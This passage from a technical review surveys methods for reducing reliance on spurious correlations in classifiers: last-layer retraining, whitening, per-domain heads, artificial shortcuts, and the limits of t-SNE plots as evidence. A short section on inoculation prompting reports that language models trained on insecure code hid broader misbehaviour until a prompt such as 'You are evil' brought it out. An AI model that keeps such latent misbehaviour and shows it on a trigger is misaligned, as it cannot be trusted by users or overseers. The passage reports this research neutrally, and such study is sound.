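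A shortcut from patches to "benign" should make malignant lesions with patches harder to classify, yet standard training did equally well on malignant lesions with and without them. After retraining, a patch made lesions of both classes easier to classify, by 13 to 18 points. One possible explanation is that the benign images have real patches and the malignant ones have pasted patches. A head that can tell the two apart can classify any image with a patch, which would improve its accuracy on the balanced validation set. DFR may thus have introduced a new dependence on the patches. The experiment does not test this explanation, but it shows that balancing the groups protects only against the attribute as the researchers have defined it.

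To examine the new heads, Le and colleagues looked at their weights. On average, 96% were zero on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds, which leaves roughly 80 and 720 of the 2,048 features in use. The ℓ1 penalty produces zeros by design, so these shares do not measure how many features responded to the patches or the background. The researchers then mapped which parts of an image activated particular features, and found three types:

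- **Patch only.** These features responded to the patch, the skin or the edge of the image. The new head gave them zero weight.
- **Lesion only.** These responded to the lesion even when a patch was present, and some received large weights.
- **Mixed.** These responded to the lesion when it was alone, but switched to the patch when there was one. The new head kept some of them.

The main objection to DFR concerns mixed features, which respond to both the lesion and the patch. A linear head multiplies each feature by a single number, so it cannot keep one response and discard the other. It could cancel the response to the patch by giving a patch-only feature a weight of the opposite sign, but the heads that Le and colleagues examined gave such features zero weight.

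The evidence for this objection is suggestive, but it comes from a few example images, and the researchers warn that activation maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not extend to other datasets. A map also shows where a feature responds, not whether the prediction would change without the patch. The researchers conclude that either logistic regression selects features poorly or standard training had not learned the core features well enough, but their experiment does not show which.

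A test on ImageNet shows more clearly that retraining the head is sometimes not enough. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, whereas people go by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when an image's texture and shape suggested different objects, a standard ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Training the whole network on images with misleading textures raised this to 81.4%. Retraining only the head on such images achieved about a fifth of that gain, reaching 34.0%.

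### Whitening the features

DFR still needs group labels for the validation set, which has 1,199 images in Waterbirds and 19,867 in CelebA. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) propose a way to improve the head without group labels. Whitening rescales and rotates the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.

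The reason this can help lies in how a penalty on the weights chooses between heads. When a linear head can classify every training example correctly, many different heads can do so. Logistic regression with a very small ℓ2 penalty, which penalises the squared size of the weights, tends towards the max-margin solution. This is the head with the smallest ‖w‖² among those that satisfy yᵢ(w·hᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example. Let λₖ be the variance of the representation along its kth principal direction, and vₖ the head's weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance 1. Then

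‖w‖² = Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ.

A direction with a large variance therefore needs only a small weight. If the background accounts for much of the variation between images, a head that relies on it has smaller weights than an equally accurate head that relies on the bird. After whitening, every λₖ is 1 and this advantage disappears. A larger ℓ2 penalty creates the same preference for high-variance directions, which whitening also removes.

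Rescaling each feature separately, as DFR does, is not equivalent. The features remain correlated, so some combinations of them still have much larger variances than others.

Holstege and colleagues proved a formula for how much the core and bias features contribute to the whitened head's score. It applies to a simplified model with one core feature, one bias feature and more noise features than training examples. In one setting, the core and bias features both have little noise, and the bias feature is five times as large as the core feature and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The formula then gives a contribution of about 0.97 for the core feature and only 0.02 for the bias feature.

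However, the formula gives the same weights as least squares, and in the noisier two-feature example least squares weighted both features almost equally. Whitening removes the advantage a bias feature gains from its size, but not the advantage it gains from predicting the label better than a noisy core feature does.

The researchers fitted heads with an ℓ2 penalty on the biased training data, weighting the two classes equally on the image datasets. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over separately rescaled ones. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, where the whitened head used directions with smaller variances but its accuracy hardly changed. This may be because negation words do not correspond to the directions with the largest variances.

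The Waterbirds result is stronger evidence than most label-free results on that dataset, because in the researchers' version the validation set is as biased as the training set. Only 13 of its 1,199 images show waterbirds on land. The researchers chose the penalty by class-balanced accuracy, which needs no group labels.

Whitening also improved DFR on this version of Waterbirds, where each balanced subset has just 52 images. It improved automatic feature reweighting (AFR) too, which replaces most of the group labels with the first network's errors. AFR weights each validation example by exp(−γp), where p is the probability the first network gives the correct label, so examples that the network gets badly wrong, many of them bias-conflicting, count more. On CelebA and MultiNLI, whitening did not significantly improve either method, probably because their heads already relied less on high-variance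 directions.

### Learning from hard examples

HSFM, the method of Yazdan Parast and colleagues, also uses the network's errors in place of group labels, but it changes the examples on which the head trains. It freezes the feature extractor and works with two sets. The support set is a small sample of training images, 16 per class on Waterbirds, whose representations H the method is free to edit. The hard set contains the validation images with the highest loss in each class, 64 per class on Waterbirds. Each round of training has four steps:

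1. Select the hard set using the current head.
2. Train a temporary copy of the head for T gradient steps on the edited representations, and call the result W′(H), b′(H).
3. Measure the loss of this copy on the hard set, and edit the support representations to reduce it.
4. After several such edits, train the actual head on the edited representations.

The third step is

H ← H − η ∇_H L_hard(W′(H), b′(H)),

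where η is the step size. To compute this gradient, the method differentiates through all T training steps of the copy. It can then determine how a small change in each training example would affect the trained head's errors on hard images. This is a form of meta-learning, which optimises the process of learning as well as its result. The number of steps matters, and with T = 1 or 5 worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell sharply.

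The table gives worst-group accuracies. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs whose surroundings differ between training and testing.

| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | HSFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| CelebA | 30.6% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| MetaShift | 64.1% | 72.8% | 77.2% |
| Dominoes | 78.6% | 90.0% | 90.4% |

DFR and HSFM differ little except on MetaShift, and their difference on CelebA is well within sampling error. The low CelebA baseline comes from a different training set, from which the researchers had discarded most images of non-blond people to balance the classes. MetaShift has only 81 validation images, too few to fit a reliable head directly, and HSFM may do better there because it uses them only to guide its edits. A method that generates new training images did better still, at 81.2%.

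HSFM uses group labels only to choose its settings, so it relies on them less than DFR does, but it still needs them. On Waterbirds it also benefits from the balanced validation set, which makes bias-conflicting examples easy to find, so CelebA is the stricter test. After standard training, HSFM adds only about three minutes of computation on CelebA and under a minute and a half on Waterbirds.

To see what the edits changed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues repeated the experiment with CLIP, a pretrained image model, and used an image generator to turn the original and edited representations into pictures. In their examples, waterbirds on water became waterbirds on land, and blond women became blond men. The method had apparently created the missing bias-conflicting examples by changing the bias attribute in the representation. It could do this only because the representation still encoded that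 attribute.

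## Encoding the attribute and cancelling its effect

Last-layer retraining works with whatever trace of the bias attribute standard training leaves in the representation. Another strategy deliberately trains the model to represent the attribute and then cancels its effect on the prediction, on the idea that a model can correct for an attribute more precisely if it knows the attribute's value. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) call this strategy "fairness through awareness" and call removing the attribute "fairness through blindness". They compared the two on the same task.

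### The CIFAR-10S benchmark

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. CIFAR-10S is a version of it with some of the images converted to grayscale. In its training set, five classes are 95% colour and 5% grayscale, and the other five have the opposite proportions. The bias attribute is the image's domain, colour or grayscale. The test set contains every photograph twice, once in each domain.

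A ResNet-18 with standard training on a mix of colour and grayscale images labelled only 89.0% of the colour test images correctly. On the same test, a network trained entirely on grayscale images reached 93.0%, and one trained entirely on colour images reached 95.1%. The first network did worse than the grayscale one even though its training included colour images, which contain everything that their grayscale copies do. It had learned to favour the five classes whose training images were mostly in colour whenever a test image was in colour.

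The main measure is mean accuracy over all 20 combinations of class and domain, so the results are not comparable with worst-group accuracies. A second measure looks at how evenly the model predicts each class in the two domains:

bias = average over classes c of max(Gr_c, Col_c) / (Gr_c + Col_c) − 0.5,

where Gr_c and Col_c are the numbers of grayscale and colour test images that the model assigns to class c. Since both halves of the test set show the same photographs, this comes close to testing reliance by intervention, although changes in opposite directions can cancel.

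### Redundant encoding

Adversarial removal, which trains the feature extractor to defeat a classifier that predicts the domain, lowered mean accuracy from 88.5% to about 84%. It also left much of the attribute in place, since a linear probe still identified the domain with 78.2% accuracy, down from 99.0% before adversarial training.

Wang and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy with redundant encoding, where features needed for the task also reveal the attribute. Their example is a bank that wants to assess loan applications without considering gender. Employment history is relevant to a loan, but the word "nurse" suggests the applicant is a woman. Hiding gender completely would require hiding part of the employment history.

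In CIFAR-10S, the object class correctly predicts the domain of 95% of the training images, so hiding the domain also hides information about the class, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiments on text.

The researchers also trained a network on colour images alone, so there was no correlation between domain and class to learn. A linear probe on its representation still distinguished colour from grayscale images with 82% accuracy. They argue that if this separation emerges naturally, preventing it is likely to harm recognition. Domains can therefore become separable without biased training, but the experiment does not show that recognition depends on the separation.

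### Predicting the class and the domain together

The first alternative to removal gives the network 20 outputs, one for each pair of class y and domain d. The network then estimates P_tr(y, d | x), the probability of each pair under the training distribution. Prior-shift correction converts this into a probability for a test distribution with different group sizes. By Bayes' rule,

P_te(y, d | x) ∝ P_te(x | y, d) P_te(y, d).

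The method assumes that images of a given class and domain look the same in training and testing, so P_te(x | y, d) = P_tr(x | y, d). Applying Bayes' rule to the training distribution gives

P_tr(x | y, d) ∝ P_tr(y, d | x) / P_tr(y, d),

and therefore

P_te(y, d | x) ∝ P_tr(y, d | x) × P_te(y, d) / P_tr(y, d).

If all pairs are equally common in testing, P_te(y, d) is a constant and drops out. The prediction is then

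ŷ = argmax over y of Σ_d P_tr(y, d | x) / P_tr(y, d).

Suppose class A is mostly in colour and class B mostly in grayscale, and that for some colour image the network gives 0.8 to "A in colour" and 0.2 to "B in colour". These pairs make up 9.5% and 0.5% of the training data. Dividing each probability by its pair's share of the data gives 8.4 for A and 40 for B, and normalising these values gives B a corrected probability of 83%. The network had favoured A only because colour examples of A were 19 times as common as colour examples of B.

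An ordinary ten-class network cannot make this correction, because each of its outputs is already summed over the two domains. Dividing by class frequency would change nothing, since each class makes up exactly 10% of the training data. In the two-feature example, the exact correction makes the log-odds of y = 1 equal to 2h₁, which is the core-only head. The bias feature h₂ helps to identify a, but a carries no information about y once the training frequencies are divided out.

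On CIFAR-10S, joint prediction reached 90.3% with the correction and 87.3% without it. The extra outputs alone do not explain the gain over standard training, since the researchers had to average five ordinary networks, with five times as many parameters, to reach 90.0%. The correction depends on accurate probabilities, but networks that fit their training data perfectly tend to be overconfident.

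### One head per domain

A joint predictor also has to learn to distinguish a colour cat from a grayscale cat, which is of no use for recognising cats. Wang and colleagues' second method avoids this by giving each domain its own ten-class head on a shared representation. Each training image updates the shared feature extractor and only the head for its own domain. At test time, the method adds the two heads' scores s(y, d, x), so it does not need to know the domain:

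ŷ = argmax over y of Σ_d s(y, d, x).

The bias attribute is constant within a domain, so it cannot help a head tell classes apart there. A head can still learn which classes are common in its domain. Each mostly coloured class makes up 19% of the colour images, and each mostly grayscale class makes up 1%. If the scores behave like log probabilities, the colour head adds log 0.19 to the scores of the mostly coloured classes and log 0.01 to the others, and the grayscale head does the reverse. These terms add up to the same total for every class, so they cancel when the heads' scores are summed. In the two-feature example, the heads' log-odds are 2h₁ + 2.94 and 2h₁ − 2.94, and their sum depends only on h₁. Exact cancellation requires the two heads' terms to be equal and opposite, which CIFAR-10S guarantees by design.

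Adding the scores also combines what the heads have learned. For each mostly grayscale class, the colour head was trained on only 250 images, while the grayscale head was trained on 4,750. When the researchers used only the head for the test image's own domain, accuracy was barely higher than with standard training.

| Method | Colour images | Grayscale images | Mean accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
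| Standard training | 89.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 0.074 |
| Oversampling of rare groups | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0.066 |
| Adversarial removal, confusion loss | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.8% | 0.101 |
| Adversarial removal, reversed loss | 84.6% | 83.5% | 84.1% | 0.094 |
| Joint prediction with correction | 91.2% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 0.040 |
| Per-domain heads, matching head only | 89.2% | 88.7% | 88.9% | 0.069 |
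| Per-domain heads, summed scores | 92.4% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 0.004 |

Giving each domain its own head and summing the heads' scores almost eliminated the measured bias, whereas adversarial removal of the attribute increased it. If the heads are linear, summing their scores is equivalent to using one linear head with the summed weights, so the finished classifier has the same form as an ordinary network and differs only in its training. Its accuracy was still below the 95.1% achieved by training on colour images alone, so it did not make full use of colour.

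The result also held when the researchers replaced the grayscale domain with cropped images, images at two lower resolutions, or ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Per-domain heads beat standard training by 3.8 to 6.2 points in these four tests. Oversampling did worse than standard training in three of them, probably because the network overfitted to the few images that were repeated.

### Gender in CelebA

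Wang and colleagues next trained networks to recognise 39 facial attributes in CelebA, with gender as the bias attribute, and evaluated the networks on 34 of these. They used mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images with an attribute above images without it. For each attribute, they weighted the images that had it so that men and women counted equally.

| Method | Weighted mean average precision |
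|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.7% |
| Adversarial removal | 71.9% |
| Per-domain heads, summed scores | 76.3% |
| Oversampling of rare groups | 77.6% |

Per-domain heads again did better than removal, but oversampling did better than both. The researchers expected this because CelebA is large and its correlations are weaker than in CIFAR-10S, so repeating rare examples causes less overfitting. Per-domain heads improved 24 of the 34 attributes, including every attribute whose positive training images were at least 80% one gender. When correlations are weaker, the harm from training each head on less data could outweigh the benefit.

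The comparison with removal is limited because the researchers considered only adversarial models that reduced a gender classifier's accuracy by at least one point, since the others were essentially standard networks. The 71.9% therefore reflects performance after removing some gender information with this method, and a gentler method might reduce performance less.

Later benchmarks also weaken the case for per-domain heads. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, compared them with other methods on ten medical datasets and found no method significantly better than standard training. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset of cars with two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object, and found that many methods reduce reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on the other. Heads defined by background alone have no way to cancel the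 object's effect. Defining a domain for each combination of background and object would cancel both effects in principle, but the head for urban scenes with urban objects would be trained on about 361 urban cars for every country car.

### Supplying an artificial shortcut

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing*, give the network the bias attribute directly during training by attaching an artificial shortcut feature to each image's representation. This feature is a vector of 100 zeros for one gender and 100 ones for the other. The network can learn from it whatever gender reveals about the label, so it has less need to infer gender from the face. At test time, every image gets the same vector of 0.5s, so classifying it doesn't require knowing the person's gender.

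The aim is to average the prediction over both possible vectors p_b:

Σ_b P(y | x, p_b) P(p_b).

Inserting the average vector is an approximation that takes little compute. If the head is linear, the artificial feature adds one constant to the scores of men and another to those of women, and the neutral vector replaces both constants with their average. In the two-feature example, this would again produce the core-only head, since the noisy bias feature adds no information once the network receives the exact value of a.

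The researchers tested the method on two CelebA labels, blond hair and "attractive". The second label records the annotators' opinion. The accuracies below are means over a test set with equal groups. The gap is the difference between men and women in the share of positive predictions, calculated separately for images with and without the attribute and then averaged.

| Label | Method | Mean accuracy | Gap (points) |
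|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | Standard training | 78.8% | 40.8 |
| Blond | Fixed artificial shortcut | 91.5% | 10.1 |
| Blond | Per-domain heads | 91.4% | 7.8 |
| Blond | Strengthened shortcut | 92.0% | 5.0 |
| Attractive | Standard training | 76.7% | 26.2 |
| Attractive | Fixed artificial shortcut | 77.3% | 24.1 |
| Attractive | Per-domain heads | 77.5% | 23.0 |
| Attractive | Strengthened shortcut | 80.5% | 5.2 |

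The fixed shortcut worked well for blond hair but hardly helped with "attractive". To find out why, Zhang and colleagues swapped the male and female vectors and measured the average change in the probability of the correct label. The change was 0.26 for blond hair and only 0.01 for "attractive". The network trained to predict "attractive" had made little use of the artificial feature and continued to use the face.

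Per-domain heads succeeded and failed on the same tasks, as expected if both methods cancel only a constant preference associated with gender. Redundant encoding may explain the failure. For instance, make-up might predict the "attractive" label within each gender and also be more common among women, so a head trained on one gender would still use it. The experiments do not test this.

The strengthened version makes the shortcut vectors trainable and forces the network to use them. For each class c, it measures the importance of the shortcut as

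α_c = s_c(x, p_b) − s_c(x, anchor),

where s_c is the score of class c and the anchor is a random vector used for comparison. Ordinary training alternates with a step that adjusts the vectors and the head to increase exp(α_y) / Σ_c exp(α_c) for the correct label y. This rewards the network for getting evidence about the label from the shortcut. At test time, the average of the trained vectors takes the place of the 0.5s.

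Across four CelebA tasks, two with gender and two with age as the bias attribute, strengthening gave an average accuracy of 85.2% and a gap of 4.2 points. Per-domain heads gave 83.3% and 11.5 points, and standard training gave 79.7% and 24.7 points. In a plot of the representations, men and women are less separated after strengthened training, so this mixing may account for part of the gain.

### Temporary shortcuts in language models

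Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to language models, with an instruction in place of the artificial feature. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4, and the others scored 0 to 2. The training prompt told the model about this pattern. The researchers then tested the model without the instruction on reviews with the opposite correlation.

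The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, while instructions about an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, did much worse. Instructions that made the untrained model use the shortcut more strongly tended to protect better against it (correlation 0.90). This resembles the finding that an artificial feature helps only if the network uses it.

The inoculated model could still use the shortcut. When the test prompt included an instruction to use it, the model relied on it more than a model trained without the instruction did. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found something similar with models trained on insecure code. Their inoculated models showed no broader misbehaviour with ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out.

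Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of additional weights. They trained one adapter to produce the unwanted behaviour, froze it while a second adapter learned the task, and then discarded the first. This also worked for behaviours that a prompt could not elicit, and with the simplest version, fewer prompts could bring the behaviour back. However, that version retained less of the desired behaviour than inoculation prompting did, and the average differences between methods across nine tests were uncertain.

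### Specialists for inferred groups

Most of these methods need to know the bias attribute in advance. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, infer groups from a network's errors and give each group its own head. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network for one to three passes through the data, so that it learns mainly the shortcut.
2. Split each class into easy examples, which the network labelled correctly, and hard examples, which it did not.
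3. Train a separate head for each part, first with the rest of the network frozen and then together with it. Weight or resample the examples so that small parts count for more.
4. Split the parts again if this does not reduce an estimate of worst-group accuracy based on the inferred groups.

At test time, the head with the highest score determines the class. The method resembles joint prediction, but it infers groups instead of using domain labels and rebalances during training instead of applying a correction afterward.

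The split finds bias-conflicting examples if the first network mostly predicts the bias attribute. With 95% bias-aligned data and a network that follows the attribute 98% of the time, about 72% of the errors are bias-conflicting. In the experiments, the hard parts contained 82.2% of landbirds on water and 73.3% of blond men. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without attribute labels. Last-layer retraining did better on both datasets, but it used labelled validation groups. The specialist heads failed on every dataset when the feature extractor stayed frozen, so the method depends on changing the representation as well.

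Garg and colleagues offer a theorem in favour of specialists. If easy and hard examples have different optimal classifiers, any single classifier has a higher worst-case error than two specialists, each applied to its own group. In a simple model with core strength μ_c, bias strength μ_s and normal noise of variance 1, the difference is

Δ = Φ(−μ_c) − Φ(−√(μ_s² + μ_c²)).

With μ_c = 1 and μ_s = 2, the single classifier's worst-group error is 15.9% and the specialists' is 1.3%, so Δ is 14.6 points.

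This advantage is unattainable in practice because someone would have to assign each test image to the right specialist. Knowing both an image's attribute and whether it is bias-conflicting would reveal the label. When all groups count equally, the attribute provides no information about the label, and no classifier that sees only the image can have an average or worst-group error below 15.9% in this model. The theorem therefore does not show that separate heads can beat a single head that ignores the attribute. The experimental gains may come from rebalancing and better features.

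### Adapters that change reliance on request

Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, keep the different kinds of evidence available and let an instruction determine how much each one counts. They work with models that combine text, images or sound. In one task, a model predicts a film's genre from its plot summary and poster, where the colours and lettering of the poster can act as shortcuts. The method freezes the original weights W and adds an adapter ΔW_g for each kind of evidence g, such as meaning, visual appearance or background:

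W′ = W + Σ_g γ_g(I) ΔW_g.

The gates γ_g(I) lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the instruction I. The researchers taught the model what the instructions mean by changing the training labels to match each instruction. An instruction to use the core evidence came with the true label, and an instruction to use shortcut evidence came with a label derived from the shortcut. They evaluated the model only on the true labels.

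To measure the effect, they calculated how strongly the log-probability of the correct label responds to a small change in each gate:

| Instruction | Sensitivity to core gates | Sensitivity to shortcut gates |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on core evidence | 0.184 | 0.071 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Ignore core evidence | 0.069 | 0.153 |

The instructions shifted the balance between the two kinds of evidence, but sensitivity to both remained above zero. Assigning the adapters to meaningful kinds of evidence gave a ratio of core to shortcut sensitivity of 2.47, compared with 1.08 for random groups.

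Sensitivity to a gate is only an indirect measure of reliance on a bias attribute, because the frozen weights W also process the poster's colours and closing a gate does not affect those weights. Chung and colleagues therefore also removed shortcut features from the inputs. This changed their model's predictions less than those of a fully fine-tuned model or one that received only a prompt.

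## What feature-space plots show

Many papers on shortcuts include a plot of the representation in which each point is an image, coloured by its bias attribute. The colours often form separate clusters for standard networks and mix for debiased ones. Researchers commonly present this mixing as evidence that the network no longer relies on the attribute. But the plot has two dimensions and the representation may have thousands, so the plot's appearance depends on how the plotting method compresses the representation.

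### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

The usual method is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. It tries to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. For images i and j with representations hᵢ and hⱼ, it first computes

p(j|i) = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖²/2σᵢ²),

which is large only if j is one of the images nearest to i. The algorithm sets the width σᵢ separately for each image so that every image has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity, usually between 5 and 50. Averaging p(j|i) and p(i|j) and dividing by the number of images gives a symmetric weight pᵢⱼ. The algorithm computes similar weights from the positions zᵢ on the page,

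qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖zₖ − zₗ‖²)⁻¹,

and moves the points by gradient descent to minimise Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is a newer method with a similar aim. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, scales the strength of the links to the local density, and then arranges the points by pulling linked ones together and pushing others apart. All the plots below use t-SNE, but the same cautions apply to UMAP.

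The distance between two clusters on the page means little, because pᵢⱼ is practically zero for any two images that are not neighbours, however far apart they are. Cluster sizes are also unreliable, because σᵢ adjusts to the local density and can make a tight cluster and a loose one look alike. A low perplexity can break a continuous cloud of points into clumps.

The most serious problem for claims about removal is that groups can overlap in a plot even when the features still encode the bias attribute. Neighbours depend on the total distance over all coordinates, and the attribute may contribute very little to that total. Suppose the bias feature from the two-feature example, h₂ = 3a + noise, is joined by 100 other features that each vary within the class with a standard deviation of 10. The average squared distance between two images is then 20,002 if they share the attribute and 20,038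 if they do not. Because the difference is less than 0.2%, an image's nearest neighbours come almost equally from both groups, and t-SNE mixes them. A linear probe with enough training data could still decode the attribute from h₂ with 99.9% accuracy.

The plot also depends on how the features are scaled. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation would make the attribute's share of the squared distance about ten times as large, without changing what a linear probe can decode.

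### Plots in which the groups mix

Alvi and colleagues plotted the 4,096-dimensional representations from their age classifiers, using test images with equal numbers of men and women at each age. Men and women formed distinct clusters after standard training but not after adversarial removal of gender. Because the test set was balanced, the gender clusters cannot simply reflect a difference in age.

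The researchers concluded that the standard network had learned the gender bias in its training data. But that network was built on one already trained to recognise faces, and its convolutional layers stayed frozen. In their separate experiment with four attributes, probes also decoded gender with 99% accuracy from standard networks trained to classify ancestral origin or head pose. The clusters may therefore come largely from the original face features. The age classifier also did not become equally accurate for both sexes when the clusters disappeared. It was 1.0 point more accurate for men before removal and 1.5 points more accurate after it, though this change may be noise.

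Seo and colleagues plotted only the non-blond faces in CelebA. Men and women were more mixed after cluster reweighting than after standard training, which the researchers call "desirable for debiasing". Bayasi and colleagues made the same kind of plot for their distillation method and got a similar result. They report average accuracy over groups defined by gender and a second attribute, such as age or smiling, and it was 5 to 12 points higher than with standard training for the six pairs they tested. They do not report worst-group accuracy for blond hair.

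Plotting only non-blond faces keeps differences in hair color from being mistaken for differences between women and men. But it leaves out blond men, usually the group with the lowest accuracy under standard training, so the plots cannot show whether that group's representation changed.

The plot for the artificial-shortcut method has the opposite limitation. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict the label "attractive", then plotted both classes together and coloured the points by gender. The label is correlated with gender, so it may account for some of the visible separation. After standard training, the prediction gap between men and women was 26 points, yet the researchers found the separation clearest in one region, marked with an oval. After training with the strengthened shortcut, they could no longer see a division by gender and concluded that the network had not learned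 bias features. The much smaller prediction gap is evidence that the network relied less on gender, but the plot cannot rule out a direction in its features that still encodes gender.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10S, colour and grayscale images overlapped in the t-SNE plot after adversarial training, but a linear probe could still tell most of them apart. The object classes had also become blurred, which a plot coloured only by domain would not have shown.

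### Gradient reversal on COMPAS

Adversarial training can also make an attribute more visible. In *Ethical Adversaries*, Delobelle, Temple and colleagues (2020) used data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The data include 12 features for each of 5,278 people, all recorded as either African-American or Caucasian. They trained a small network with three hidden layers to predict the risk score and plotted its last hidden layer for people in the test set.

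Without any fairness measure, the two racial groups were slightly separated in the plot. With gradient reversal, which should have hidden race, they were clearly separated. Probes agreed with the plots:

| Measure | Standard training | Gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a newly trained probe for race | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of the built-in adversary | – | 0.44 |
| Gap between races in positive predictions | 46.6 points | 5.7 points |
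| Accuracy | 71.5% | 56.7% |

The adversary did slightly worse than guessing, so anyone who relied on its score would have concluded that the representation no longer encoded race. Delobelle and colleagues explain that reversing the gradient does not guarantee that the attribute is removed. The shared layers can continue to learn race while the adversary's weights adapt too slowly to the changes in those layers.

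Race became easier to decode even as the predictions became more similar across races. That similarity is not clear evidence that the classifier relied less on race, because accuracy also fell by almost 15 points, and less informative predictions tend to differ less between groups.

The researchers then added training examples altered to make a separate classifier fail, and kept their original labels. The plot of this third network showed the racial groups mixed together. The gap in predictions was 2.6 points, and accuracy was 79.4%. The researchers report no probe of this network, so their claim that the combined method repaired the representation rests on the plot. The plot is weak support, because it had taken a probe to show how badly the adversary's score misrepresented the previous network.

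### Clusters and accuracy on CelebA

Le and colleagues compared feature-space plots of three networks that classify hair colour. After standard training, non-blond test faces clustered by attributes such as gender, and worst-group accuracy was 49.7%. The second network was pruned with DCWP, an earlier method that uses a network's early mistakes to find images that probably conflict with the bias. Worst-group accuracy rose to 73.2%, but women still formed a distinct cluster. The third was pruned with PRUSC, the researchers' own method. The faces were mixed together in its plot, and worst-group accuracy reached 89.7%.

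DCWP seems to show that worst-group accuracy can rise by more than 23 points while the bias groups remain apart. But the per-group accuracies, which the researchers report for a smaller network, suggest a different reading. The last row is for last-layer retraining.

| Method | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.5% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 50.2% |
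| DCWP | 75.9% | 92.7% | 97.0% | 81.8% |
| PRUSC | 90.5% | 90.8% | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| New last layer (DFR) | 84.9% | 85.6% | 94.9% | 85.6% |

Accuracy on non-blond women is low here because the training sample contained only 1,558 of them, compared with 53,483 non-blond men. DCWP greatly improved accuracy on blond men, but the plot includes only non-blond faces. Among those, DCWP narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women only from 20.4 points to 16.8, while PRUSC reduced it to 0.3. For these three methods, the visible gender clusters therefore match the accuracy gap in the class plotted, and DCWP is a weaker counterexample than its overall score suggests.

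For age, however, PRUSC's plot does not match its accuracy results. The plot mixes young faces with women and people with beards, but among non-blond faces the accuracy gap between young and older people widened from 3.4 points to 11.4, and the classifier became less accurate on older people than on young ones. Grey hair that looks blond might contribute, but the researchers did not test that explanation. The plot would not reveal the problem because it does not use colour to compare young people with otherwise similar older ones.

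Last-layer retraining can change a classifier's accuracy without changing the clusters in its t-SNE plot. t-SNE uses only the representations, and retraining the head leaves them unchanged, so the standard network and the classifier with the new head share the same clustered plot. In the main comparison, worst-group accuracy was 49.7% for the standard network and 88.3% with the new head. In the smaller network, the new head reduced the gap between non-blond men and women from 20.4 points to 0.7.

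This argument holds however good the plotting method is. Even a perfect picture of all 2,048 dimensions would be identical for the two classifiers, because whether a classifier relies on gender depends on how its head uses the representation. Visible clusters therefore cannot show that a classifier relies on gender. Complete mixing would be more informative, since a head cannot treat two groups of one class differently if their representations have the same distribution, but a t-SNE plot cannot show that mixing is complete.

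### Mixing that does not improve the classifier

In *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2024) give an example of groups mixing without much benefit. They trained networks to detect cats in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which cats often appear with couches. In the feature-space plot of a standard network, images with and without cats were well separated when there was no couch, but partly overlapped when there was one.

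The researchers compared three methods that look for bias without attribute labels: DebiAN, which trains a second network to find biased groups; PGD, which resamples images according to their gradients; and BPA, the cluster reweighting of Seo and colleagues. They read the plots as showing that all three drew images of the same class closer together but failed to correct the decision rule. Their own method uses image captions to find that cats and couches tend to occur together, then samples the training images so that couches are equally common with and without cats.

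| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.9% | 93.5% |
| DebiAN | 82.1% | 90.2% |
| BPA | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| PGD | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Caption-based resampling | 90.6% | 94.1% |

The results for DebiAN and BPA support the claim that mixing within a class does not always help. BPA's mixing of men and women accompanied a large gain on CelebA, but here BPA improved the worst group by only 0.4 points. But PGD improved it by 3.5 points, so the plots did not reliably show which methods worked.

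The researchers also drew a straight dotted line through each plot to mark the network's decision boundary, and used it to judge how linearly separable the classes were. A t-SNE plot does not support that judgment because t-SNE bends and stretches the original space. A flat boundary in the representation may not appear as a straight line in the plot, and classes that overlap in the plot may be linearly separable in the representation.

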